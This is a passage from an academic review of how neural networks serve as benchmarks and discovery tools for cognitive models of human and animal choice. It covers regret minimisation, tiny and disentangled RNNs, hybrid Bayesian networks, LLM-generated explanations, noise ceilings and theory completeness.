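In Q-learning, the values that drive the choice are also the only memory of the past. Each module of Memory-ANN instead keeps a separate internal state, which can hold any summary of past rewards or past presses, and computes the values afresh from it. Memory-ANN matched the standard RNN even though it is more constrained. It applies the same rule to every key, lets the values of unpressed keys decay exponentially, handles rewards and actions in separate modules, and adds the results. Eckstein and colleagues conclude that people's choices follow these restrictions, or come so close that an RNN gains nothing by dropping them.

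Unlike a Q-learner, the fitted Memory-ANN computes no prediction error, because its new value for a key doesn't depend on the old one. It converts the latest reward to a value through an S-shaped curve that changes with the network's internal state. The most important dimension of that state controls how steep the curve is, and so how strongly a difference in points changes the value. This dimension rises a little after large rewards and falls a little after small ones. Other dimensions track either the last few rewards or the whole history. The same reward produces a larger value late in a block than early on, which could help a person shift from exploring the keys to sticking with a good one.

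Two checks suggest that this memory does more than improve the model's fit. The steepness dimension correlated with how quickly people responded, although the training data contained no response times. When the researchers let each fitted model play the task on its own, Memory-ANN also reproduced habits that the simpler models missed. People pressed the same key about 6.9 times in a row on average, compared with 7.5 for Memory-ANN, 5.5 for Context-ANN and 4.5 for RL-ANN. People also tended to try all four keys once in a row, and Memory-ANN did this nearly as often.

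One result from these simulations explains why a Q-learner fails. People who had pressed a key twice were more likely to press it again if it gave 40 points and then 60 than if it gave 80 and then 60, as if they expected the trend to continue. A Q-learner with any learning rate between 0 and 1 does the opposite, because its value is a running average and the earlier 80 pulls the average up.

Some of the gap may come from differences between people. Eckstein and colleagues fitted one set of parameters to everybody, so Best RL has a single learning rate for all 862 people, while a network with a memory can pick up a person's style during the block and adapt its predictions. They concluded from extra analyses that this adaptation does not account for Memory-ANN's lead, but they allow that differences between people may contribute to some of their results.

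Memory-ANN's readability is also debatable. Its modules have known functions, but the reward module has 32 hidden units, and the description above comes from probing them after the model was fitted. The researchers also wrote some handcrafted models with an extra memory variable, such as a learning rate that rises after surprising outcomes. These scored slightly better than Best RL but still fell far short of the RNN.

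### Scientific regret minimisation

Replacing modules works when a theory has a few parts with clear inputs. Another method compares a theory with a black box one situation at a time. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) argue in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* that a theory's largest errors in large datasets are mostly noise. Instead of examining the largest errors to find what the theory missed, as is usual, they propose using a neural network to identify the errors the theory could have avoided and examining only those.

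Let $f$ be the true function that describes behaviour, $g$ the theory, $y$ the observed data and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise. Then the expected squared error of the theory against the data is

$$E\big[(y-g)^2\big] = E\big[(f-g)^2\big] + \sigma^2$$

Only the first term on the right is the theory's fault. If $\hat f$ is a network's prediction, the expected squared difference between network and theory is

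$$E\big[(\hat f-g)^2\big] = E\big[(f-g)^2 + 2(f-g)(\hat f-f) + (\hat f-f)^2\big]$$

Two terms that depend on the network's error replace the noise. When they sum to less than $\sigma^2$, the network is more useful than the data for finding the theory's faults.

Suppose that people choose option A with probability 0.6 in some situation and the theory predicts 0.5. An observed choice is either 1 or 0, so the theory's squared error is 0.25 on every trial. On average, 0.01 of that comes from the theory's wrong prediction and 0.24 from noise in people's choices. If a network's predictions are typically off by 0.05, in a direction unrelated to the theory's error, the expected squared difference between network and theory is 0.0125, and four-fifths of it comes from the theory's error. This breakdown no longer holds when the two errors are related. If the network makes the same mistake as the theory,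 their predictions agree and the method doesn't detect the mistake.

Agrawal and colleagues compared a handcrafted model with a neural network on data from the Moral Machine, an online survey about which people or animals a self-driving car should kill when it cannot save everyone. They used 15.2 million decisions in which an empty car had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians. The handcrafted model gave each type of character a utility, added these up for each group, and subtracted penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally. It had 22 parameters and correctly predicted 75.6% of held-out decisions, compared with 76.8% for a neural network with over 3,000 parameters.

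The theory differed most from the data on a dilemma in which a car was heading for four humans, with a dog and three cats on the other side. In the data, 99.4% of 649 people chose to kill the humans. In 44 similar dilemmas, between 11% and 26% made that choice, so the data point was almost certainly faulty. The theory differed most from the network on dilemmas in which humans were crossing illegally and animals legally. Most people saved the humans, but in the theory the penalties for swerving and for breaking the law outweighed a human life. The researchers added a rule that favours humans over animals regardless of other factors, along with similar rules for age, sex and other contrasts. After four rounds, the theory's accuracy was 76.8%, the same as the network's.

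Searching for patterns in this way can produce false ones, so the researchers ran three preregistered experiments with about 2,000 new people. The first confirmed an exception they had needed to add, that people protect criminals less than other humans. Participants saved criminals over dogs 11 to 28% less often than they saved other people over dogs, and all 18 comparisons were significant. The second tested whether people excuse unaccompanied children for crossing illegally, and found three of the four predicted differences. The third, on how people treat pedestrians when there is no crossing signal, found all four.

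The board game gave a less complete result. Most positions after the opening occurred only once in the data, and on 2.7 million test positions the handcrafted model's favourite move differed from the person's. Kuperwajs and colleagues sorted positions by how much the model's predictions differed from the network's and examined those with the largest differences by hand. They found that people like to open in the corners, and that the model often missed immediate threats because its search discarded defensive moves before examining them. Giving threats their own weight fixed this. A third change, which allowed for people valuing rows that no longer have room for a win, brought no further improvement.

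The best version improved the NLL by 0.03, a tenth of the original gap of 0.30, so the method can find real faults without closing most of the gap. The Moral Machine was an easier case because the gap was small and the data already had meaningful columns, one for each type of character. In 4-in-a-row, the researchers had to invent the columns.

Both studies needed a huge dataset and a person to read through the failures. Centaur, the language model trained on 160 experiments, removes the need to train a new network for every task. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Centaur's developers asked the language model DeepSeek-R1 to explain people's choices in one experiment, turned the explanation into a model, and improved that model by studying choices that Centaur predicted but it did not. In *Automated scientific minimization of regret*, Binz, Rmus and colleagues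 (2025) automated the last step as well.

Their test case was an experiment in which people judge which of two products is better from the ratings of four experts, who are right 90, 80, 70 and 60% of the time. The system begins with a simple strategy in code, such as following the best expert who has a preference. It fits the program to each participant and lists the choices on which the program's NLL exceeds Centaur's by at least 0.05. It then asks a second language model, Qwen3-32B, to improve the program, given the code and the list. After five rounds the average program had an AIC of 80.7, close to Centaur's 72.5, and the best program had 71.7. Many of the programs gave extra weight to the best expert, a strategy between following that expert alone and weighing all four.

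Binz and colleagues say that these models predict at the noise ceiling, but their evidence is weak. The ceiling is just Centaur's score. The AIC is calculated on the same choices whose prediction errors the language model had been reading, and it penalizes fitted parameters but not the search through programs. A test on new participants would be more convincing.

Systems from 2026 also collect their own data. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026) describes AutoCog, in which language-model agents write competing theories as code, design experiments that separate them, recruit people online, and work out why the losing theories failed. A preregistered study with new participants confirmed the distinctive predictions of one of AutoCog's theories. In *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation*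 (2026), a critic agent chooses summary statistics and checks whether data simulated from a model match people's data on them. The next round of models targets the mismatches. This critic compares the model with data rather than with a black box, and averaging each statistic over many choices removes much of the noise.

### More data, larger gaps

As the bias-variance trade-off implies, the gap usually begins in the handcrafted model's favour, reverses, and widens as the data grow.

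On the Moral Machine data, the 22-parameter theory did well on small samples and hardly changed as the researchers added more, while the network started poorly and overtook it. With millions of decisions, even AIC favoured the network, because its penalty for 3,000 parameters is almost nothing when spread over that many. In risky choice, theories written by people beat the networks when there was only as much data as in the largest earlier experiments. Learned curves needed about a fifth to a quarter of the new data to overtake handwritten ones. Eckstein and colleagues found that the RNN's lead over Best RL grew with the number of training blocks, and they attribute part of its success to giving every participant different payoffs.

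More data can also change how handcrafted theories rank. Cumulative prospect theory, the most popular modern version of prospect theory, predicted better than the original on small samples but slightly worse on the full dataset. Peterson and colleagues suggest that small samples explain its popularity, and perhaps also why psychological theories have stayed simple.

The gap can't keep widening as datasets grow, because part of every choice is random. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, successive doublings of the training data, taken from Centaur's dataset, improved the NLL of a 14-billion-parameter language model by 0.016, 0.013, 0.009 and 0.008. By that stage, adding more participants to the same experiments helps little. Most bandit datasets are far smaller, and on those a readable model may match a network only because the network has too little data to do better.

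## Can a neural network be made readable without losing accuracy?

In the work described so far, the neural network served as a benchmark or a source of hints, and a person or a search program wrote a separate, readable model. Some researchers instead try to make the network itself readable by shrinking it, penalizing the information it stores, starting its training from a theory, or training it to write out its reasons.

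### Networks with one to four units

Ji-An and colleagues fitted tiny RNNs to individual monkeys, rats and mice in three tasks. In reversal learning, one of two options pays off more often, and the two swap without warning. In the two-stage task, each option usually leads to its own second state but sometimes to the other option's, and the state determines the chance of a reward. The third task is a harder version of the two-stage task that also swaps which option usually leads to which state.

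The RNNs were compared with more than 30 classical models. Model-free ones, such as Q-learning, update an action's value directly from its reward. Model-based ones work out the value from the states an action leads to. Bayesian ones track the probability that each option is currently the better one. On every animal dataset, an RNN predicted better than all of these models. Networks with two units scored best for the two monkeys and not significantly worse than the best network for the four rats. For the 17 mice, which did a harder task, the networks needed four units. Larger networks predicted no better.

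Each tiny RNN also beat every classical model with the same number of dynamical variables, so its advantage must come from its update rule rather than from storing more variables. The RNNs have 4 to 40 times as many parameters as the classical models, which lets them learn update rules that a model with only a few parameters can't express.

Ji-An and colleagues infer that the animals' behaviour is low-dimensional, meaning that the past affects the next choice through only one to four numbers. On simulated choices from known strategies, the best RNN had as many units as the strategy had variables. The estimate is less certain for real animals. Adding units sometimes made the predictions worse, which the researchers attribute to too little data, and an animal that tracks five things could appear to track only two if its record is too short.

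### A network that fits in one plot

With two options and one unit, everything the network carries into a trial is a single number. Ji-An and colleagues express it as the log odds of choosing option 1:

$$L = \ln \frac{P(A_1)}{P(A_2)}$$

At $L = 0$ the animal is indifferent, and at $L = 2$ it picks option 1 with probability 0.88. After each trial, $L$ changes by $\Delta L$. A trial has only four possible outcomes (either option, with or without a reward), so a plot of $\Delta L$ against $L$ with four curves describes the whole model. Where a curve crosses zero, that outcome does not change the animal's preference.

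A simple learner moves $L$ a fixed fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards a target $L^*$, so $\Delta L = \alpha(L^* - L)$. Plotted against $L$, $\Delta L$ is a straight line with slope $-\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.3$ and a target of 2, a reward for option 1 raises $L$ by 0.6 in an indifferent animal ($L = 0$) and by 1.2 in one that preferred the other option ($L = -2$). If the plot is curved, the learning rate depends on how strong the preference already is.

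Each classical model has a recognisable plot. In model-free learning, unrewarded choices pull $L$ towards zero, where the animal is indifferent. In the Bayesian model, an unrewarded choice of option 1 has exactly the same effect as a reward for option 2, so nothing pulls $L$ towards zero. When an animal with a strong preference gets a surprising reward from the option it dislikes, its preference changes a lot in the model-free model but only a little in the Bayesian one.

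For one monkey, the plot of the one-unit RNN mostly looked model-free, since unrewarded choices led to indifference and unexpected rewards caused large changes. But it also had three features that none of the classical models contained. Its lines were curved. The two curves for unrewarded choices separated at strong preferences, which suggests that the tendency to repeat choices varies with the strength of the preference. And repeated rewards pushed the monkey further towards one option than the other.

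Each trial moves the state of a two-unit network through a plane, so its dynamics are drawn as a map of arrows instead of a curve. In the monkey's map, the value of an option drifted towards the value of the other option after an unrewarded choice, whereas standard forgetting rules make it drift towards zero. Ji-An and colleagues added this drift to a model-free learner. The new model beat the version with ordinary forgetting and nearly matched the two-unit RNN, so for this monkey a handcrafted model could capture almost all of what the network had learned.

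*Automated Discovery of Sparse and Interpretable Cognitive Equations* describes SPICE, which automates this last step. It fits an RNN and then searches for short equations that reproduce the network's dynamics. On a human two-armed bandit, its equations outperformed existing models.

Reading a strategy off a network assumes that the network responds to rewards as the animal does, and good predictions don't guarantee this. *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (Xie, 2026) tested networks trained on the choices of simulated people whose strategy was known. The test swapped each person's rewards for someone else's but kept their choices. When the simulated people relied on rewards alone, the swap raised the true strategy's negative log-likelihood (NLL) by 2.07 per trial. The three networks' NLL rose by only 0.08 to 0.46, although one of them predicted almost as well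 as the true strategy when given the correct rewards (0.39 against 0.36).

The networks could rely less on rewards because past choices carry much of the same information. Someone who keeps pressing a key has probably been winning with it. A plot of how such a network responds to a reward would make rewards look less important than they were. Ji-An and colleagues' results are somewhat protected against this error because their tiny RNNs recovered known strategies from simulated reversal and two-stage data, and they tested several of the new features separately. Xie's networks learned from pooled data on many simulated people, so his result may not apply to networks fitted to one animal.

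### Learning from a larger network

A tiny RNN needs 500 to 3,000 trials from each subject. Ji-An and colleagues reduced this number with knowledge distillation, in which a small network learns from a larger one. The large "teacher" network learns from all subjects at once, with a label for each subject. The small "student" network then trains on one subject's trials, but it learns to match the teacher's probability for each option instead of the subject's actual choice.

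A probability is much more informative than a choice. If an animal picks option 1 with probability 0.7 in some situation, estimating that probability with a standard error of 0.05 takes 84 choices in the same situation. The teacher supplies an estimate on every trial, but the student also learns the teacher's mistakes. For a representative mouse on the harder two-stage task, a tiny RNN trained by a teacher needed 350 trials to beat the best classical model of the same dimensionality, compared with 3,000 without a teacher.

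This made human data usable, even though each person did only 150 to 200 trials. Each of the three tasks had between 918 and 1,961 participants. Student networks with two to four units beat every classical model with the same number of variables, but networks with 5 to 20 units predicted best. A plot with 20 axes is unreadable, so Ji-An and colleagues approximated each network's trial-by-trial changes with a linear regression. According to the regression for the four-armed bandit, a reward for one key sometimes lowers the value of the others.

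A reader can simulate a one-unit network by hand, using its four curves rather than its 40-odd weights to follow the monkey from trial to trial. The networks that predict people best are readable only through an explanation fitted afterwards, and a linear explanation leaves out the kind of curvature seen in the monkey's plot.

### Charging a network for information

Miller, Eckstein and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Model Discovery via Disentangled RNNs*, used a network with five internal variables and a penalty on what it stores. Each variable has its own small network that computes its updates, so the rules stay separate. Every value that passes from one trial to the next, or into an update rule, goes through a noisy channel. A value $z$ comes out as a random draw from a normal distribution with mean $mz$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and training sets $m$ and $\sigma$. On each trial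 the channel costs

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(m^2z^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2\right)$$

With $m = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$ the penalty is zero, but the output is pure noise, so the channel is closed. An open channel with $m = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.1$ has a penalty of about 2.3 when $z = 1$. Training minimises the NLL plus $\beta$ times the total penalty. With $\beta = 0.03$, this channel stays open only if it lowers the NLL by at least about 0.07 per trial. With $\beta = 0.001$, a reduction of about 0.002 is enough.

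Miller and colleagues first tested the method on simulated agents. After training on the choices of a Q-learner, the network used two of its five variables, and these tracked the values of the left and right options. A second agent kept one running average of all its rewards and one preference between the options. The network trained on this agent's choices also used two variables. One was updated from rewards alone and the other from choices, rewards and the first variable, as in the agent itself.

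Miller and colleagues then fitted the network to the choices of 20 rats on a two-armed bandit. The best handcrafted model of these rats has three components: fast reward-seeking, a slower tendency to repeat choices, and a very slow "gambler's fallacy". With a penalty of $\beta = 0.003$, the network predicted about as well as this model. With $\beta = 0.001$, it predicted slightly better than the handcrafted model and tied with a standard RNN. They report no ties at the two stronger penalties.

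One rat's network gained variables as the penalty $\beta$ was reduced. At $\beta = 0.03$ it had one variable, which mixed reward-seeking with repetition. At 0.01, a second, slower variable for repetition appeared. At 0.003 there was a third, very slow variable that altered the update rules of the other two, whereas the slow component of the handcrafted model only adds to the choice. The strongest penalty therefore gave the smallest network but not the clearest one, because its only variable combined two effects.

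Later results are mixed. Jain, Daw and colleagues (2025), in *Simultaneous modeling of behavior and dopamine with disentangled RNNs*, fitted a disentangled RNN to the choices of mice on a two-armed bandit, then used the same variables to predict the mice's recorded dopamine. On dopamine, the network did slightly better than a Q-learner with forgetting that was fitted to dopamine alone. On choices, its normalized likelihood was 0.602, against 0.617 for the Q-learner and 0.5 for guessing, so its lead over chance was about an eighth smaller than the Q-learner's. The dopamine result is some evidence that the variables correspond to something in the animal, because the network learned them from choices only.

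These networks do best on the requirement that each part have a known meaning. A reader can see which inputs each variable receives and plot how it changes. But a researcher chose the label "repetition" by looking at the plot, and Miller and colleagues describe the fitted network as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

Researchers can also decide what some parts of a model represent before training it, as Eckstein and colleagues did with their hybrids. In *Flexible inference for animal learning rules using neural networks*, Liu, Geadah and Pillow (2025) studied mice learning to report which side of a screen a stimulus appeared on. Their model's decision rule has two weights, one for the stimulus and one for side bias, and a neural network determines only how those weights change with experience. The model predicted held-out mice better than classical learning rules did. The fitted network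 changed the weights more after a run of rewarded trials.

### Starting from a theory

Disentangled RNNs need a lot of data because they begin as flexible networks. *Disentangling Interpretable Cognitive Variables That Support Human Generalization* describes a complex task that only 41 people had done. To work around the shortage of data, the researchers trained the network first on artificial choices from a handcrafted model and then on the people's choices.

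In *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026) used a similar method for concept learning. One of their four tasks is the number game. A person sees a few numbers between 1 and 100 that a hidden computer program generated, then judges which other numbers it would produce. The classic Bayesian model considers 5,084 hypotheses, such as "even numbers" or "numbers between 50 and 60". It gives each a prior probability and assumes that the program picks at random from the numbers that fit its rule.

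Lake and colleagues sampled 100,000 artificial problems from this model and trained a network with 30 million parameters to answer them. Its answers to new problems had a correlation of 0.997 with the Bayesian model's. They then continued training on human judgments and kept the version that did best on validation data. The table gives the log-likelihood of held-out human responses, which is the NLL with its sign reversed. Values closer to zero are better.

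| Model | Number game | Logical rules | Shepard categories | Instruction learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian model | −31,332.6 | −79,023.3 | −5,554.4 | not computed |
| Network trained to imitate it | −31,435.7 | −77,249.9 | −5,601.1 | −466.4 |
| Network trained on human data only | −31,465.2 | −106,926.3 | −5,924.7 | −1,653.6 |
| Imitation first, then human data | −28,157.9 | −69,423.8 | −5,260.8 | −343.6 |

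In the logical task, people learn rules such as "the largest blue object in the set". The Shepard categories divide eight objects that vary in shape, colour and size, and in the instruction task people learn instructions in an invented language. The combined recipe had the best results throughout, and the network trained on human data alone had the worst. That network is a weak black box because it had little training data, which in the instruction task came from only 166 people.

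The fine-tuned network shows where people depart from the Bayesian model. Suppose the program has produced 66 and 78, which are both even and both multiples of 6. The numbers up to 100 include 50 even numbers but only 16 multiples of 6. If the program picks at random, this pair is $(50/16)^2$, or nearly ten, times as likely under "multiples of 6" as under "even numbers". The Bayesian model therefore gives "multiples of 6" a probability of 0.53 and "even numbers" 0.05. The fine-tuned network's predictions fit a weight of 0.46 on "even numbers", and people also made little use of the multiples of 6.

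People also favoured simple rules in the logical and instruction tasks. In the logical task, they were tempted by "blue" when the rule was "the largest blue object". In the instruction task, 24% of their errors came from translating each word into one symbol, compared with 44% for the fine-tuned network and 10% for the network that only imitated the Bayesian model.

Much of the gain in the number game didn't require a network. Lake and colleagues also fitted the Bayesian model's parameters to the human judgments. Adjusting only the prior probabilities didn't help. Also letting each hypothesis have an arbitrary probability for every number, which takes 518,569 parameters, raised the log-likelihood to −28,736.7, 82% of the way to the fine-tuned network's. But this model isn't very readable either, because a hypothesis called "multiples of 6" can produce any number.

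Nobody can follow 30 million weights, so the network can be read only through explanations made afterwards. Lake and colleagues approximate its predictions as a mixture of hypotheses from the Bayesian model. For example, after 8, 80 and 48, the mixture gives 0.26 to "multiples of 8", 0.24 to "ending in 8" and 0.17 to "even numbers". Rudin's objection applies because the mixture is only an approximation. Lake and colleagues add that the mixture can't reveal a hypothesis that the Bayesian model lacks. People who saw 8, 80 and 48 also accepted all the numbers in the eighties, a pattern that even the fine-tuned network missed.

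### Language models that give reasons

In *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) tried to explain human decisions in plain English. They used choices13k, the risky-choice data of Peterson and colleagues, and Qwen-2.5-7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. In one problem, people choose between a certain $27 and a gamble with a 90% chance of $25 and a 10% chance of $92. About 71% take the gamble, which is worth $31.70 on average.

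For each problem, the language model generates 12 answers, each with step-by-step reasoning followed by the predicted percentage of people choosing each option. The reward for each answer is one minus the distance between the predicted and actual proportions. Training makes high-reward answers more likely, without examples of correct reasoning.

On 1,462 held-out problems, the language model with reasoning had a mean squared error of 0.0148, a typical error of 12 percentage points. The same model trained directly on the proportions, without reasoning, had an error of 0.0144. The difference was not significant, so giving reasons reduced accuracy very little. The mixture model of Peterson and colleagues, which uses the payoffs and probabilities directly, had reached 0.0113. The method needs a capable language model. With a 2-billion-parameter model, the error was 0.0526 with reasoning and 0.0162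 without.

The reasons mostly mention expected value and risk aversion, and Zhu and colleagues suggest that theorists should therefore pay more attention to rational accounts of choice. That follows only if the reasons describe how people choose, and the reasons may not even describe how the language model reaches its prediction.

To find out, Zhu and colleagues cut the final estimates from the answers and swapped the reasoning between the trained and the untrained model. Each model then had to make a prediction from the other's reasoning:

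| Reasoning supplied | Untrained model's error | Trained model's error |
|---|---|---|
| Its own | 0.0694 | 0.0148 |
| The other model's | 0.0212 | 0.0695 |

When given the untrained model's reasoning, the trained model predicted as badly as the untrained one, so its predictions depend on the reasoning it is given. Zhu and colleagues also asked the models trained without reasoning to write some. Giving this text to the untrained model didn't improve its predictions, so the text didn't contain what made those models accurate.

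The swap doesn't show which part of the text matters. The reasoning often ends with a conclusion about what most people will do, and a model could copy this conclusion and ignore the steps before it. A better test would be to change a single step, for example by removing the appeal to loss aversion, and check whether the model's prediction changes.

One control experiment casts doubt on the language model's explanations of its predictions. Zhu and colleagues replaced the human data with artificial choices that depended only on the number of possible outcomes, so that two-thirds of simulated people preferred a gamble with one outcome to a gamble with two, whatever the payoffs. The model learned to predict these choices with an average error of about 3 percentage points. Its explanations mentioned complexity more often as training went on, but aversion to complexity, the only mechanism at work,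 still ranked about 6th among the mechanisms it cited, up from about 16th. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the model kept giving familiar explanations because the prompt still described the task as predicting human choices.

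## How much of behaviour can any model predict, and can a neural network tell us?

The work described so far used the score of the best large neural network as the target for handcrafted models, hybrids and tiny networks. That score reflects both the randomness of the choices, which no model can remove, and the network's own error.

### Splitting a score into noise and error

Suppose that, given everything a model receives as input, a person will choose option $k$ with probability $p_k$, and the model gives that option probability $q_k$. If the person picks $k$, the trial adds $-\ln q_k$ to the NLL. Its expected contribution is therefore $-\sum_k p_k \ln q_k$. Writing $\ln q_k$ as $\ln p_k - \ln(p_k/q_k)$ splits this into two parts:

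$$-\sum_k p_k \ln q_k \;=\; \underbrace{-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k}_{\text{entropy}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_k p_k \ln \frac{p_k}{q_k}}_{\text{divergence}}$$

The entropy measures how random the choice is and does not depend on the model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, because $\ln x \le x - 1$ for any positive $x$, so minus the divergence is at most $\sum_k p_k (q_k/p_k - 1) = \sum_k q_k - \sum_k p_k = 0$. The lowest expected NLL is therefore the entropy, and only a model that gives the true probabilities reaches it. In a learning task the true probabilities change with every press and reward, but the expected NLL is still the entropy plus the divergence on each trial, and so also on average.

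If the true probability of choosing the first of two options is 0.8, the entropy is 0.500 nats, and a perfect model has a normalized likelihood of only $e^{-0.500}$, or 0.61.

| Probability the model gives | Expected NLL | Divergence | Normalized likelihood | Share of explainable part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (chance) | 0.693 | 0.193 | 0.50 | 0% |
| 0.7 | 0.526 | 0.026 | 0.59 | 87% |
| 0.8 (true) | 0.500 | 0 | 0.61 | 100% |
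| 0.9 | 0.545 | 0.044 | 0.58 | 77% |

The explainable part is 0.693 − 0.500 = 0.193, and a model that predicts 0.7 captures 0.167 of it, or 87%. An overconfident model that predicts 0.9 does worse, although both are 0.1 away from the true probability of 0.8. The normalized likelihoods in the table all lie between 0.50 and 0.61, so small differences can matter. The model that predicts 0.7 scores less than two percentage points below the best possible score but misses about an eighth of the explainable part.

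The true probability in this calculation depends on the model's inputs. Wang and Wilson (2026), in *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, give the example of a diner who avoids a favourite restaurant because an ex has just walked in. The diner is following a rule, but the choice would look random to a modeller who did not record who was in the restaurant. Adding an input can lower the entropy but never raise it, so each ceiling on prediction is specific to a set of inputs.

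### Asking the same question twice

Researchers can estimate the entropy without a model by putting a person in the same situation more than once. If the person independently picks one of two options with probability $p$ each time, two answers agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which is 0.68 for $p = 0.8$. An estimate of the best possible score based on repeated measurements is called a noise ceiling.

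Vision studies routinely repeat trials to estimate how well any model could predict a person's responses. In *The Elementary Operations of Human Vision Are Not Reducible to Template-Matching*, the second half of each 100-trial block repeated the first half in a new order. According to the paper, if a person gives the same response on a share $x$ of repeated trials, the best possible model would match their responses on a share between $x$ and $(1+\sqrt{2x-1})/2$ of trials. For $x = 0.68$, that range is 0.68 to 0.80.

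The range exists because the same agreement can arise in different ways. If the person has an 80% preference on every trial, a model that always predicts the preferred answer is right 80% of the time. If the person is instead certain on 36% of trials and guesses on the other 64%, they still agree with themselves on 0.36 + 0.32 = 68% of trials, but the best model is right only 68% of the time. The best normalized likelihood is 0.61 in the first case and 0.64 in the second. Repetition therefore narrows down the ceiling, but determining it requires repeating each situation many times.

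These limits matter for claims that a model predicts behaviour as well as any model could. *Modeling second-order boundary perception* tested five observers twice on the same 1,000 images. Two of its three types of model agreed with the observers almost as often as the observers agreed with themselves, with median differences of 0.009 to 0.022, none significant. The paper treats self-agreement as an upper bound on model performance. By the calculation above, self-agreement is the lowest value that bound can take, so a model that matches it could still improve by always giving the likelier answer.

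Learning tasks rarely offer even this much, because the situation includes the whole history. On the four-key task, each trial has 400 possible outcomes (four keys and 100 possible point values), so there are 64 million possible histories after three trials. With two keys and a win or loss, there are about a million after ten trials. Two people, or two blocks from the same person, almost never share a history beyond the first few trials.

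Wang and Wilson found a way around this for one choice per game. Their 65 participants played games with two slot machines, and the computer told them which machine to play in the first four trials of each game. The researchers could therefore repeat the same plays and payoffs several minutes later without telling the participants. They compared only the first free choice in each pair of games, because the histories can diverge after that.

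If people chose the worse machine with probability $p$ and the noise was entirely random, the two choices would differ with probability $2p(1-p)$, or 42% for $p = 0.3$. If the noise was entirely a hidden response to what they had seen, the two choices would never differ. The observed rate of disagreement fell between these predictions in every condition. A model with both kinds of noise attributed at least 14% of the variability to the plays and payoffs, and up to 86% to randomness. Some of that 86% may come from causes unrelated to the machines, such as what the person was thinking about at the time.

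### Completeness

It is much easier to put the same question to many people than to put it to one person many times. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, used this to define a theory's completeness, the share of the achievable improvement over a naive baseline that the theory delivers:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\text{error}_{\text{naive}} - \text{error}_{\text{theory}}}{\text{error}_{\text{naive}} - \text{error}_{\text{best}}}$$

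The 87% in the table above is a completeness score, with chance as the baseline. To estimate the best achievable error, the economists used a lookup table that predicts the average training response for each situation. It assumes nothing about how situations relate, so with enough responses per situation it approaches the best prediction possible from those inputs.

The first test used 8,906 answers from 179 students. For each of 50 lotteries, the students stated the guaranteed amount of money they considered as good as the lottery. The error is the mean squared difference between predicted and stated amounts.

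| Model | Error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value of the lottery | 103.81 | 0% |
| Expected utility theory | 99.67 | 11% |
| Cumulative prospect theory | 67.38 | 95% |
| Lookup table | 65.58 | 100% |

An error of 67.38 is only slightly above the table's 65.58. Nearly all of the remaining error comes from people disagreeing about the same lottery, which no model can predict from the lottery alone.

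The opposite happened when people tried to write down random sequences of eight coin flips, and the task was to predict the last flip from the first seven. Guessing 50% gives a squared error of 0.25. The best published theory reached 0.2492, and even the lookup table reached only 0.2441. The theory was therefore 14% complete, meaning that it achieved 14% of the lookup table's improvement over guessing.

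Completeness also depends on which situations the experimenter chose. Fudenberg and colleagues tested a theory of how people play an unfamiliar game. The theory assumes that some players act as if their opponent chooses at random, and that others try to outthink those players. It was 68% complete on one set of games and 97% complete on another, where one action was much better than the rest against a random opponent.

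The lookup table works only when many responses share each row. The coin-flip data had about 164 responses for each of the 128 possible openings. Fudenberg and colleagues also trained bagged decision trees, a standard machine-learning method, on all their data, and they never beat the table. Using only 70% of the data barely changed the table's error, so more responses would have helped little. The method fails on a bandit task because there are almost as many rows as trials.

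### Averaging over people changes the ceiling

The lookup table gives everyone the same prediction, so differences between people count as noise. Suppose half of a group choose option A with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1. A model with no information about who is choosing can do no better than predict 0.5, which gives a normalized likelihood of 0.50. A model that also receives each person's subgroup as an input can reach 0.72, so the ceiling depends on the model's inputs as well as on people's behaviour.

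Fudenberg and colleagues saw this in the lottery data when they sorted people into three groups by their answers to five lotteries and gave each group its own table. The best error fell from 65.58 to 55.45, although part of the drop may come from the different test set. Prospect theory with separate parameters for each group had an error of 57.14, again close to the limit. A theory can therefore be 95% complete for the average person and still leave out much that is predictable about individuals.

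Averaging the data, instead of the predictions, raises the ceiling on predictive accuracy. In risky choice, researchers often predict the proportion of people who pick a gamble. If each of 25 people picks it with probability 0.8, the observed proportion has a standard deviation of 0.08, so a perfect model has a mean squared error of 0.0064. On single choices, its error is 0.16. A model that predicts proportions almost perfectly may still predict any one person's choices poorly, and its score can't be compared with scores on individual choices.

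### Restrictiveness

High completeness has two possible explanations. The theory may describe how people choose, or it may be flexible enough to fit almost anything. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang, in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, separate the two by fitting the theory to invented data. They draw random prediction rules $f$ that meet a few basic requirements, find the version of the theory closest to each, and compare its error with that of the baseline:

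$$r = \frac{E\big[d(F, f)\big]}{E\big[d(f_{\text{base}}, f)\big]}$$

Here $d(F, f)$ is the distance from $f$ to the best-fitting version of the theory $F$. A restrictiveness $r$ of 0 means the theory can fit every random rule, and 1 means it fits them no better than the baseline.

For the lotteries, the random rules had to assign each lottery a value between its two prizes and assign higher values to better lotteries. Prospect theory, with three parameters, had a completeness of 0.95 but a restrictiveness of only 0.28, so it could fit most of these random rules fairly closely. Disappointment aversion, a two-parameter theory in which people give extra weight to outcomes that let them down, was more restrictive, at 0.47, but it fit people's real behaviour poorly, with a completeness of 0.27.

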